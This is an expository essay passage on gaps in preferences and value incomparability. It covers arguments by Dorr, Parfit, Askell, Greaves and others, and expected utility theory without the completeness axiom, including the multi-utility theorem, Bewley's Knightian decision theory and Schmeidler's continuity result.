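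### Is a good career better than one that isn't good?

Dorr and colleagues go further than Broome, arguing that no English comparative, whether "funnier", "healthier" or "better", allows gaps between things it applies to at all.

Part of their evidence is how people reason. Anyone told that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's would infer that Kyle's is better. If the two papers could be incomparable, this inference would be a mistake, because Taylor's could fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. One objection is that people who say such things may be assuming that the papers are comparable. If so, "even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−" should sound odd to someone who suspects that the papers aren't comparable, but it doesn't.

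Their other main argument starts from the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't. Take a career as a clarinettist, the same career with $10 more in salary, and a legal career that is supposedly unranked against both. Suppose the better-paid clarinet career is good and the other is not. If the legal career is good, it is better than the worse-paid clarinet career, and if it is not good, it is worse than the better-paid one. Either way, the legal career is not unranked against both.

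So if the legal career really is unranked against both clarinet careers, either both clarinet careers are good or neither is. The same reasoning applies to the next $10, using another legal career, and to the $10 after that. Since chains like this seem to connect all careers, either every possible career is good or none is.

Someone who believes in gaps could say that the chain breaks exactly where good careers begin, so that no good career is ever unranked against one that isn't good. But careers on either side of this line are just as hard to compare as any others. The chain would also have to break at "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", which would leave hardly any room for gaps.

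It seems better to reject the principle, as Johan Gustafsson has done for "good". *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) also defends gaps against the arguments that rest on the principle. The four-future example shows how the principle could fail. Suppose a good life needs more than 5 for work and more than 5 for family. A life with 6 for each is good, and B, with 0 and 10, is not. But the both-standards rule does not rank the good life above B, because B is far ahead on family. B fails to be good because it lacks something a good life needs, and this doesn't put it below every good life.

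Perhaps the principle sounds so obvious because people hear "not good" as "worse than the standard for being good", and anything worse than the standard is worse than anything that meets it. Dorr and colleagues reasonably reply that if Cassidy is happy and Riley is neither happy nor unhappy, Cassidy still seems to be the happier of the two. Anyone who believes in gaps has to deny some sentences that almost every English speaker would accept, which is a real weakness of the view.

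Still, this is mainly evidence about what "better" means. Dorr and colleagues allow that someone could introduce a new term for a relation with gaps, and that such a relation might be worth studying. Whether people's preferences have gaps is partly a question about psychology.

### Does everyone have complete preferences?

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, also answer the psychological question. To prefer tea to coffee, they say, is just to like tea more than coffee, and "like more" is a comparative. If comparatives have no gaps, then everyone has complete preferences, including irrational people. On their view, when people seem to have no preference between two careers, they either have one that they don't know about or like the two equally. They admit that almost nobody else believes this. They support the link between preferring and liking more with translations.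 The natural way to say "I prefer tea to coffee" in Irish means roughly "tea is better with me than coffee", and the Finnish means "I like tea more than coffee".

This is the most direct defence of Russell's claim in the philosophical literature on gaps, but it would also rule out one of his examples. "More than" is transitive, so by the same reasoning nobody could have the circular preferences of his pizza diner. Dorr and colleagues acknowledge this consequence and advise readers who can't believe it to dispute the link between preferring something and liking it more.

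One could define preferring A to B as being disposed to choose A when offered both, which seems to have been Leonard Savage's view. A person could then reliably take A+ over A but have no settled disposition between A+ and B. Dorr and colleagues reply that philosophers of mind gave up decades ago on defining mental states by behaviour. That is true, but this definition is closer than theirs to something an observer of choices could check. *The Case for Incomparability* also questions whether a rule about language can establish so much about minds.

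Even if every person's preferences are complete, it may be vague what they are. Someone choosing between A and B would then definitely have one of the three rankings in the table, but it might not be definite which one. Russell's claim that the question of which film you prefer has an answer would, in a sense, be right. But if vagueness means that no fact picks out one of the rankings, watching the films again would not reveal the answer.

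### What a hard choice calls for

On all these views, it is a mistake to choose A when A+ is available, but they differ on how to choose between A+ and B.

Chang and many others hold that if the two options are incomparable, reason cannot justify choosing either, because justification requires a comparison. Andersson and Herlitz point out that theories that tell people to bring about the most good then give no guidance. They also see an opportunity, since Sartre's student could invent his own solution and so shape who he is.

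If A+ and B are on a par, Chang thinks a justified choice is at least possible, and Rabinowicz thinks people are allowed to follow their own preference. If the ranking is vague, each option is best on some admissible weighting, and the person has to settle on a weighting or choose without one. Dorr and colleagues think there is almost always a single thing you ought to do, which suggests that you should keep looking for it. Donald Regan's view that hard choices are only cases of ignorance suggests the same.

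| View | Is there a total ranking? | Can anyone know it? | What a hard choice calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (Regan) | Yes | In principle, though perhaps not in practice | Finding out more, then a best guess |
| Incomparability (Raz) | No | There is none to know | A choice that no comparison can justify |
| Parity (Chang) | No | There is none, but people can know that two options are on a par | A choice that reason may still be able to justify |
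| Parity as permissible preference (Rabinowicz) | Not of value, though each person may have one | People may know their own | Following your own preference |
| Vagueness (Broome) | Many admissible ones, none definitely correct | No single one to know | Settling on a weighting, or choosing without one |
| Complete but vague (Dorr and colleagues) | Yes, and everyone's preferences are complete too | Often not | Looking for the one thing you ought to do |

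## Are whole futures harder to compare than everyday options?

Two jobs in the same city differ in a few respects, such as pay, hours and colleagues. Two futures can differ in thousands, from how many people ever live to whether anyone still reads novels. If gaps arise when different standards favour different options, comparing whole futures might produce far more of them. (Nobody could hold two whole futures in mind either, but Russell's films are supposed to deal with that.)

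Adding criteria can make two futures harder to rank. Suppose two futures have independent scores on d criteria, there are no ties, and each future is equally likely to be ahead on any criterion. As under the both-standards rule, a person prefers a future only if it wins on every criterion. A particular future does so with probability (1/2)^d. Either future could win, so the chance of a preference is 2 × (1/2)^d, or 2^(1−d). That is 50% for two criteria, 6.25% for five and about 0.2% (one pair in 512) for ten.

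This overstates the problem, because few people require a future to be better on every criterion before they prefer it. Suppose someone thinks a point on any criterion is worth between half a point and two points on any other. They will then prefer one future to another if its total lead on the criteria where it is ahead is more than twice its total deficit on the rest.

The criteria are also unlikely to be independent, since peace, health and wealth tend to go together. The table shows how often the person has a preference when we change one assumption at a time. We assume that differences in score follow a bell curve, and the correlated column uses a correlation of 0.5 between any two criteria.

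| Criteria | Must win on all, independent | Must win on all, correlated | Trade-offs allowed, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 42% |

The percentages still fall as we add criteria. But if we make both changes together, the person ranks about 88% of pairs on two criteria, and the share levels off at about 78% as we add more. These figures aren't estimates for real people, because we invented the correlation and the limits on trade-offs, but they show that having many criteria isn't enough to make most pairs of futures unrankable.

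### More people or better lives?

Some criteria, such as the number of people who will ever live, hardly matter in everyday choices but matter a great deal when comparing whole futures. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that, however many people have very good lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Anyone who ranks futures by total happiness has to accept this claim.

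In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit 2016), Parfit tries to avoid the conclusion by appealing to what he calls imprecision. He thinks that when two things differ greatly in kind, they can't be precisely equally good, and neither can be better by a precise amount. They may instead be *imprecisely equally good*, which means that neither is better, but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. This is the same pattern as in the small-improvement cases. Parfit says this imprecision doesn't come from vague concepts or ignorance. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang argues that he is really describing parity.

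The argument he wants to block compares a series of 100 possible worlds. Quality of life is at level 100 in the first, 99 in the second, and so on down to level 1, where lives are barely worth living. Each world has vastly more people than the one before. If a big enough gain in population always makes up for a slight loss of quality, each world is better than the one before it. "Better than" is transitive, so the last world is the best.

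Parfit denies that any of these steps is an improvement. Neighbouring worlds are at most imprecisely equally good, so each world is not worse than the one before. But "not worse than" isn't transitive when comparisons are imprecise, so the last world can be much worse than the first.

A crude rule shows that this is consistent. Say that a world is better than a more populous one if its quality of life is at least 20 levels higher, and that otherwise the two are unranked. The rule never produces a circle. It ranks the first world above the last and leaves every pair of neighbours unranked. Of the 4,950 pairs, 1,710 are gaps, all between worlds fewer than 20 levels apart. (Parfit's own view has no exact cut-off like this. He expects zones with indeterminate borders.)

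The same argument applies to a single life, which brings it closer to Russell's films. If a much longer life of slightly lower quality were always better, then after enough steps, an immensely long life with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops would be better than the best life an adult could live. Parfit rejects this as well. If he is right, no quantity of the baby's pleasures is as good as the adult's life, even though more of them is always better and each addition counts for as much as the last. Ordinary numbers can't represent that, because a total that grows by equal amounts eventually passes any fixed number.

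He faces a more serious difficulty with a different argument, which uses three worlds.

| World | Number of people | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| First | N | 100 |
| Mixed | N | 101 |
| | a million times N | 95 |
| Equal | as many as in Mixed | 99 |

Mixed seems better than First, because the original N people are better off and everyone else has a life nearly as good. Equal seems better than Mixed, because for each person who drops two levels, a million people rise four. If both judgments are right, Equal is better than First, and the additional people outweigh a slight loss in quality of life. Repeating the argument leads to the conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than First.

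Parfit replies that Equal and Mixed are only imprecisely equally good. He admits that this claim "would not be in itself plausible", but defends it by arguing that the Repugnant Conclusion is harder to believe. That is a reasonable way to argue because, according to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, every way of avoiding both this conclusion and even worse ones violates some intuitive condition.

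But it is weak evidence that anyone's preferences actually have a gap. In the case of the lawyer and the clarinettist, people find a gap in their preferences when they compare the two careers. Most people who compared only Mixed and Equal, however, would surely prefer Equal. Parfit infers the gap from his confidence about a different pair of worlds, and someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion has no reason to accept that inference.

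### Futures that never end

The value of an endless future may not add up to a finite total, and two such futures can both contain infinite happiness. Economists usually describe an endless future as an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the well-being of each generation. They have asked whether a complete and transitive ranking of all such lists can meet two further conditions.

1. *Pareto*: if no generation is worse off in one list and at least one is better off, that list is better.
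2. *Finite impartiality*: rearranging the scores of finitely many generations makes a list neither better nor worse.

Impartiality can't extend to every infinite rearrangement. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, gives an example from Luc Van Liedekerke. It starts with the list 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0... and raises the second generation from 0 to 1. By Pareto, the new list is better. Yet both lists contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and impartiality across all rearrangements would rank them equally.

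In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some complete ranking meets both conditions. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) sketches the proof. It starts with a partial ranking that puts one list above another if, after rearranging finitely many entries, no generation is worse off in the first list and at least one is better off. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a theorem by Edward Szpilrajn shows that some complete ranking extends the partial one.

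Szpilrajn's theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume they can pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule. The proof therefore shows that a ranking exists, but not how it orders the difficult pairs.

Zame showed that no better proof could supply the answers, using only a weaker Pareto condition, that a list is better if *every* generation is better off. Without the full axiom of choice, the axioms that economists and analysts normally use cannot settle whether a suitable ranking exists. Even with that axiom, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove from the standard axioms of set theory that it meets all the conditions. Luc Lauwers reached a similar result by showing that any such ranking would produce a "non-Ramsey set", another object that mathematicians obtain from the axiom of choice but cannot describe explicitly.

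Zame also claimed, mistakenly, that a complete ranking of this kind must treat almost all pairs of lists as ties. In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen slightly modified Svensson's proof to obtain a ranking with a strict preference between the two lists in almost every pair. Zame's other theorems still hold.

Rules that people can write down tend to leave some pairs of lists unranked. The *overtaking criterion*, for example, ranks one list above another if the first list's running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. It ranks neither 1, 0, 1, 0... nor 0, 1, 0, 1... above the other, because the first list leads by one after every odd-numbered generation and the totals are tied after every even-numbered one.

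Completeness is easy to get back if a person isn't impartial. Someone who gives each generation 1% less weight than the one before can add up any list and compare the totals. Their ranking is complete, transitive and explicit, and it satisfies Pareto. Many philosophers would call it unfair to later generations, but a preference doesn't have to be fair. The theorems are therefore a problem for impartial rankings of endless futures, rather than for Russell's claim about what a given person prefers. (An endless film would be a problem for him, since the viewer could never finish it.)

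### Clement and Stormy

Askell argues for much more widespread incomparability. She compares worlds by how well individual people fare, rather than generations, and relies on four assumptions.

1. *Transitivity* of "at least as good as".
2. *Pareto for people*: if two worlds contain the same people and nobody is worse off in one of them, that world is at least as good. If somebody is also better off there, it is better.
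3. *Permutation*: given any two worlds and any one-to-one reassignment of their inhabitants' roles, there is another pair of worlds exactly like the first except for who plays each role.
4. *Qualitativeness*: if two pairs of worlds differ only in which particular people play which roles, the worlds in each pair compare in the same way.

In one of her examples, two worlds each consist of infinitely many islands with four people on each. In Clement, three people on each island are happy and one is unhappy, while in Stormy one is happy and three are unhappy. Nobody lives in both worlds. Clement looks obviously better.

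Suppose Clement is at least as good as Stormy. Divide each world's people into three infinite groups, and imagine a double of each world that looks exactly the same but contains the other world's people.

| World | C1 | C2 | C3 | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | happy | unhappy | unhappy | – | – | – |
| Stormy | – | – | – | happy | happy | unhappy |
| Clement's double | – | – | – | happy | unhappy | unhappy |
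| Stormy's double | happy | happy | unhappy | – | – | – |

The groups can fill these places because each has infinitely many members. Only some of the happy people in Stormy come from S1, but S1 has enough members to provide three for every island in Clement's double.

Stormy contains the same people as Clement's double. S2 is better off in Stormy and nobody is worse off, so Stormy is better than Clement's double. The two doubles compare as the originals do, so if Clement is at least as good as Stormy, Clement's double is at least as good as Stormy's double. Stormy's double is better than Clement, because C2 is better off there and nobody is worse off. By transitivity, Stormy is better than Clement, which contradicts the supposition that Clement is at least as good as Stormy. So Clement is not at least as good as Stormy. A similar argument with different groups shows that Stormy is not at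 least as good as Clement.

The method covers many other pairs of worlds. Suppose two worlds each have countably many inhabitants, with nobody in common. If both have the same best and worst levels of well-being, and each has infinitely many people at both levels, Askell's assumptions imply that the worlds are incomparable. She gives similar results for worlds with the same or overlapping populations.

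Many readers will be more confident that Clement is better than they are in at least one of the four assumptions. Permutation is open to doubt if some facts about people are essential to them. For instance, if nobody could have had different ancestors, then not everyone could fill every role in every world. Askell replies that many reassignments would still be possible, so restricting the assumption would reduce the incomparability without removing it.

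Another response is to give up Pareto and compare ever larger regions of space. Clement is ahead in every large region, which matches most people's intuition. But this method can rank a world above one that is better for everyone. In a case that Askell takes from the philosopher James Cain, everyone lives forever and starts out happy, while a sphere of suffering slowly expands through an infinite universe. At every moment there are infinitely many happy people outside the sphere, yet each person is happy for only a finite time and then suffers forever. They would all be better off in a world where everyone starts out miserable and a sphere of happiness expands.

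In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Askell said that conflicts between such basic principles should trouble us, though she didn't consider the question urgent. The question would matter less if our choices affected only finitely many generations. We could then use the overtaking criterion to add up the gains and losses and rank any two futures, however long the part they share. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson say that substantial problems remain unsolved in scenarios where present acts have infinite and predictable effects.

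### When nobody knows where an act will lead

Real choices are harder still because people don't know which future will follow. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves separates two kinds of ignorance about the distant effects of an act. Helping a stranger across the road illustrates one kind. It may slightly change when several people get home, and so which children they have. One of those children might become a tyrant, but so might a child born because you didn't help, and you have no reason to think either more likely. Greaves thinks you can ignore such possibilities because they cancel out.

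Other effects don't cancel out so neatly. Giving away malaria nets saves children's lives, but it may also change a country's population size, economic growth and politics. We have reasons to expect some of these effects to be good and others bad, but no obvious way to weigh those reasons against each other. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*, and suggests that a range of probabilities may describe a person's beliefs in this situation better than a single probability.

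A range of probabilities can create a gap in someone's preferences between acts even if they rank every future. Suppose a donation is certain to do 1,000 units of good soon. It also changes, by somewhere between −1 and +1 in 100,000, the chance of a distant future worth a billion units more than the alternative. That adds between −10,000 and +10,000 units, so the expected value of donating lies between −9,000 and +11,000. Suppose also that the person prefers one act to another only when every probability in the range favours it, a rule on which the economist Truman Bewley built a decision theory. Then they prefer neither donating nor keeping the money. Another 500 units of immediate good would raise the range to between −8,500 and +11,500, and they would still prefer neither, so the small-improvement test shows that they aren't indifferent.

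Critics can say that a rational person should settle on one probability, even if the evidence doesn't single one out. But even if ranges of probability are reasonable, the resulting gap is in preferences between acts with unknown results. Someone who watched Russell's films of both futures from beginning to end would no longer need probabilities, so the gap would disappear. Cluelessness is therefore a reason to expect gaps in people's preferences about what to do, but not in their ranking of the futures themselves.

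### Flourishing and catastrophe

Many pairs of futures are easy to compare. Almost everyone would readily choose a peaceful, prosperous century over a nuclear war that leaves a few starving survivors. The war is worse for health, freedom, knowledge, friendship and almost anything else people care about, because destroying a society damages all of these together. This is nearly enough to support Russell's weaker claim that people would recognize a catastrophic future if they saw it in detail.

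A clear ranking doesn't require a common unit either. In Chang's example, achieving a lifetime's goal is clearly better than eating a gourmet meal. Parfit's argument needs imprecision only between worlds of fairly similar quality, and he is certain that the first world in his series is better than the last. Even Askell's argument doesn't apply to two infinite worlds if everyone flourishes in one and everyone suffers in the other, because it requires the worlds to overlap in how well their people fare.

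Gaps in people's rankings may therefore occur mostly between futures that are good to a similar degree but in different ways. Such gaps could still be common in the choices people think about. Someone deciding between two careers has usually ruled out the terrible ones, and the remaining options are often close in overall value but very different in kind.

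## How does decision theory work without the completeness axiom?

Decision theorists can drop completeness and keep most of expected utility theory, but they then need a set of utility functions instead of just one. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021), von Neumann and Morgenstern found it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealization, and they imagined, but did not develop, a utility made up of several numbers. *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries* (Sauro, 2017) quotes them as calling it "a question of fact" how often people can neither state a preference nor call two options equally desirable.

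Expected utility theory covers preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a known probability, and a certain future counts as a lottery with one outcome. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) derives the expected utility theorem from four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries, and the other two are new.

- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change the preference between them. Someone who prefers A+ to A also prefers a coin toss between A+ and B to a coin toss between A and B.
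- *Continuity*: weak preferences survive limits. If p gradually approaches some lottery and the person weakly prefers p to q all the way, they weakly prefer that final lottery to q as well. The same holds if q changes too.

Anyone who satisfies all four axioms has a utility function u such that they weakly prefer p to q exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for p as for q. Theorists relaxing the axioms mostly started with independence, because experiments had shown people violating it. Hara and colleagues remark that completeness got far less attention.

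### Aumann's utility function

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, was the first to work out systematically what follows from dropping the completeness axiom. He thought none of the axioms described real people accurately, but completeness was the only one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as an ideal.

He looked for a single function u that respects the preferences a person does have. If they strictly prefer lottery p to lottery q, u(p) must be greater than u(q), and if they are indifferent, u(p) and u(q) must be equal. The value of u for a lottery must also equal the expected value of u over its outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, such a function exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a mild form of continuity.

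Under Aumann's continuity axiom, if a lottery between X and Y is better than Z however small the chance of X, then Z is not better than Y. Someone who cared about family above all, and about work only to break ties, would violate it. If X is better than Y for family, and Z differs from Y only in having better work, then for this person any chance of X, however small, makes the lottery better than Z, even though Z is better than Y.

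But nobody can recover the preferences from Aumann's function. In the example of working abroad (A), staying near family (B), the slightly improved job abroad (A+) and the compromise (C), suppose the person judges a lottery by its expected score for work and its expected score for family. Adding the two scores gives one such function.

| Future | Work | Family | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 11 | 1 | 12 |
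| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Ranking the options by their sums preserves the preference for A+ over A, but it also adds a preference for A+ over B and a tie between A and B, neither of which was in the original preferences. Giving family twice the weight produces another function of the same kind, which ranks B highest.

The function is still useful because a person who always picks the available option with the highest number will never pick an option if they could have one they prefer. With either function, they won't pick A when they could have A+. Their choice will be acceptable, but the numbers won't show that others were acceptable too.

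*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* has been corrected twice. In the first correction, Aumann (1964) reported that Theorem B was false as he had stated it. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as work and family do in the example, or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one. Theorem C needed a similar correction. The second correction is a one-page note, *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2019).

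### The multi-utility theorem

If one function hides the gaps, the obvious remedy is to use several. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which came out in a journal in 2004, proved that this always works under suitable conditions. A person's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

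p ≽ q exactly when E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U,

where E[u(p)] is the expected value of u under p. This is called a multi-utility representation. If a single function will do, preferences are complete and we are back with von Neumann and Morgenstern. If two functions in the set rank p and q in opposite ways, there is a gap. Indifference requires p and q to have equal expected values on every function in the set, so a person with many utility functions will rarely be indifferent between very different things.

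In the example, U contains the work score and the family score. Unlike the sums, these two functions reproduce the original preferences exactly, with one preference and five gaps.

A coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 for work and 5 for family, while C scores 4 and 4. So the person prefers the toss to C, although they prefer neither A nor B to C. Nobody with a total ranking and a single utility function could have these preferences, because if neither A's utility nor B's is above C's, their average can't be above it either.

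Anyone who satisfies the other three axioms, and has at least one gap and at least one strict preference, will show the same pattern for some set of options (which may themselves be lotteries). The pattern is a little strange because, whichever way the coin lands, the person gets a future that they don't prefer to the one they gave up. Some critics of the independence axiom object to it on similar grounds.

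Gaps also disrupt the usual way of measuring utility. To measure how good C is, an economist would pick a worse future and a better one, then ask what chance of the better one would make a gamble between them exactly as good as C. Suppose C scores 4 for work and 4 for family, the worse future scores 2 and 2, and the better one scores 12 and 6. If the chance of the better future is below 20%, C is better on both standards. Above 50%, the gamble is better on both. In between, the gamble is better for work but worse for family, so the person has a gap throughout that range and is not indifferent at any chance.

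Some textbook versions of the axioms assume that an exact point of indifference exists. Sauro compares six sets of axioms that are equivalent when preferences are complete, including one that makes this assumption, and finds that without the completeness axiom, some are stricter than others and some bring completeness back indirectly. "Expected utility theory without completeness" is therefore several theories, and someone who wants to allow gaps in preferences has to check that the remaining axioms permit them.

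Dubra and colleagues also need the outcomes to form a compact metric space. In such a space, there is a distance between any two outcomes, and every infinite sequence of outcomes contains an infinite part that gets ever closer to some outcome in the space. Any finite set of outcomes qualifies, and so does the set of all salaries from zero to a million dollars. The set of all possible futures may not, because if lives or populations can grow without limit, a sequence of ever larger futures need not approach any particular future. Other versions of the theorem avoid this requirement by restricting the lotteries. For example, *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) deals with lotteries with finitely many possible results.

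Having infinitely many outcomes causes a further problem. A weaker form of continuity concerns only mixtures of two lotteries, as the chance of one of them shrinks to zero. Dubra and colleagues knew that this condition is enough when there are finitely many outcomes, and asked whether it is enough in general. McCarthy and colleagues proved that it isn't.

An additional axiom, countable domination, repairs the result by limiting how many levels of importance a person's preferences can have. It requires a list, possibly infinite, of pairs of options in which one is preferred to the other. The difference in value within *any* such pair, on the list or not, must be at most a finite multiple of the difference within some pair on the list. Hardly anyone has intuitions about this axiom, so it is hard to say whether a reasonable person's preferences over futures would satisfy it.

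### How much of the set is fixed?

More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. Dubra and colleagues showed exactly when two sets do, and McCarthy and colleagues generalized the result. The preferences stay the same if you multiply any function in the set by a positive number or add a constant to it. They also stay the same if you add to the set a sum of positive multiples of its functions, or a function that such sums approach in the limit. Two sets represent the same preferences only if these changes can expand both into the same largest set.

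Adding the sum of the scores to the set {work, family} therefore makes no difference, since a lottery that is ahead on both is ahead on the sum. Similarly, of the three weightings that illustrated vagueness earlier (work counts double, both count equally, family counts double), the equal weighting is redundant, because adding the other two gives three times the equal weighting.

Replacing work and family with those two outer weightings does change the preferences. A+ beats C on both, so the person now prefers A+ to C, a pair they could not rank before. The narrower the range of weightings a person takes seriously, the fewer pairs they leave unranked. If the range narrows to a single weighting, they have a total ranking.

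You can also multiply all the family scores by 100 and leave the work scores alone without changing any preference. The theorem thus gives each standard its own scale but no common unit for comparing them. Averaging the functions in the set is therefore not a neutral way to fill the gaps in the preferences, since A+ has the highest average with the original scores but B does after the multiplication.

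### All of them or just one?

Raleigh replied to the small-improvement argument by keeping completeness and giving up transitivity. Hara and colleagues show what expected utility theory looks like in that case too. Their general result uses several sets of utility functions, which they call coalitions. A person weakly prefers p to q if every coalition contains at least one function on which p does at least as well as q. If preferences are transitive and continuous, each coalition can have just one member, and the result reduces to the multi-utility theorem.

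If work and family form a single coalition, the person weakly prefers p to q when p does at least as well on *some* standard, rather than on *every* standard as the multi-utility theorem requires. A is ahead of B on work, and B is ahead of A on family, so the person weakly prefers each to the other and counts as indifferent between them. They are also indifferent between A+ and B, but they strictly prefer A+ to A, which is ahead on neither standard.

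These are the complete but intransitive preferences that Raleigh thought the argument might reveal. The same two scores produce them, and changing "every" to "some" turns each gap into a tie. So it is hard to see what else about the person would make one description right rather than the other, unless people can recognize a gap in themselves or gaps affect what they do.

### Gaps from beliefs and gaps from tastes

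The multi-utility theorem applies when the odds are known, so any gap in a person's preferences must come from what they care about. But an unclear probability can also produce a gap, as it did for the donor whose gift might affect the distant future. For a simpler example, suppose a job offer is worth 10 to someone if the new employer survives and 0 if it goes bankrupt, while staying put is worth 5. If they can only narrow the chance of survival to between 40% and 70%, the job's expected value is between 4 and 7. It could be worse or better than staying, so they may have no preference.

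Bewley built a theory around such cases in *Knightian Decision Theory*, which first appeared in 1986. It uses one utility function and a set M of probability distributions, rather than a set of utility functions. A person weakly prefers option f to option g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in M. *Conservative Updating* (2021) defines M as closed and convex, so someone who takes both a 40% and a 70% chance of an event seriously must also take every chance in between seriously.

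The name refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley added an assumption of inertia, by which people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it. Under this assumption, the person with the job offer stays where they are, but they would keep the new job if they already had it and were offered their current situation instead.

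Learning the true odds would close this kind of gap, so such a gap does not contradict Russell's claim about the two films. Denying the claim requires gaps in tastes, like those of someone who knows what each future would bring but is still torn between work and family. *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) makes the same distinction for investors, who may lack knowledge of the market or have imprecise tastes.

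*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) studies how the two kinds of incompleteness are related, using preferences over acts whose results depend on facts the person is unsure of. It proves that, given independence and continuity, a limited form of completeness holds exactly when the preferences can be represented by either a single probability distribution and a set of utility functions, or a single utility function and a set of distributions.

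An example shows how having both kinds of gap differs from having only one. Suppose an employer will send someone abroad (A) if a contract goes through and leave them near their family (B) if it doesn't. The chance that the contract goes through is between 40% and 70%. Is there a lottery between A and B, with known odds, that is definitely at least as good as the employer's arrangement?

If only work matters, a lottery with a known 70% chance of going abroad is at least as good as the posting, whatever the true chance of the contract. If work and family both matter but the person is certain that the chance of the contract is 60%, a lottery with a 60% chance of going abroad is exactly as good. If both matter and the chance of the contract is also unclear, no lottery is certain to match the posting on both. The chance of going abroad would have to be at least 70% to guarantee a match on work,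 and at most 40% to guarantee one on family.

Career decisions probably involve both kinds, and later theorists have combined them. *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences* gives axioms for a model in which a person prefers one option to another only if every probability distribution and every utility function favours it. Borie (2023), in *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom*, does the same in Leonard Savage's setting, which assumes no known odds.

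### When continuity forces completeness

Schmeidler (1971) proved in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations* that a strong enough version of continuity rules out incomplete preferences. Yet Hara and colleagues call continuity a basic regularity condition that no experiment can test.

*A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness* (Giarlotta and Watson, 2020) restates Schmeidler's theorem. The theorem applies to transitive preferences, with at least one strict preference, over a *connected* space of options, which roughly means that the options don't split into two groups with a clean break between them. Lotteries over a fixed set of futures form a connected space because you can get from any lottery to any other by gradually shifting the probabilities. Schmeidler also assumes two kinds of continuity.

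- *Closed*: weak preferences survive limits. If you weakly prefer X to Y all the way as X approaches some limit, you weakly prefer the limit to Y.
- *Open*: strict preferences survive small changes. If you strictly prefer X to Y, you also strictly prefer anything sufficiently close to X.

Both conditions also apply when Y is the option that changes. Together they imply that preferences are complete.

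For the main step of the proof, suppose there is a gap between V and W, and consider the options that are worse than both. By the open condition, a small enough change to one of these options leaves it worse than both. Any limit of such options is also worse than both. By the closed condition, the limit is at most as good as V and at most as good as W. If it were exactly as good as V, then V would be at most as good as W, and there would be no gap between them. The same argument rules out its being exactly as good as W.

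A group with this property has no boundary, so in a connected space it must contain either everything or nothing. It can't contain everything, because V is not worse than itself. So no option is worse than both V and W, and by the same reasoning none is better than both. But the rest of the proof shows that if the person has even one strict preference, some option must be either worse than both or better than both, so the gap between V and W is impossible.

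The conflict shows up in the work and family example once we allow futures that tie on one standard. Suppose A scores 10 for work and 0 for family, and B scores 11 and 0. If the person prefers B to A, the open condition fails, because lowering B's family score by a hundredth of a point creates a gap. Suppose instead that they prefer one future to another exactly when it scores higher on both standards. Then they prefer futures that score 11 for work and 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 for family to A. These futures approach B, but the person has a gap between A and B, so the closed condition fails.

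The two conditions are equivalent for complete preferences over lotteries, but theorists who allow gaps have to choose between them. Dubra and colleagues keep the closed condition and give up the open one. Özgür Evren keeps an open condition, and so has to use sets of utility functions differently. McCarthy and colleagues point out that anyone who satisfies independence, Evren's condition and even a weak form of the closed one has either complete preferences or no strict preferences at all. Theorists can also avoid the choice by redefining preference, since Edi Karni showed in 2011 that gaps are compatible with all the continuity conditions under some nonstandard definitions.

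Schmeidler's theorem is a weak argument for completeness, even though each of its conditions sounds harmless, because little is lost by giving up the open condition. In the example, the condition fails only for pairs that tie exactly on one of the standards. A+ beats A on both standards, so the preference for A+ survives any small enough change. And a person who cares about two things that they can't trade off has good reason to violate the condition, because for them nothing makes up for even the smallest loss on one standard.

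### Where do the utility functions come from?

The multi-utility theorem shows that a suitable set of utility functions exists for a person's preferences, but it gives no way to find those functions without asking about the preferences. In the example, we knew that the person cared about work and family, and we built the preferences from those. Nobody has a list like that of what matters to a person across whole futures, and estimating several utility functions from someone's choices is harder than estimating one.

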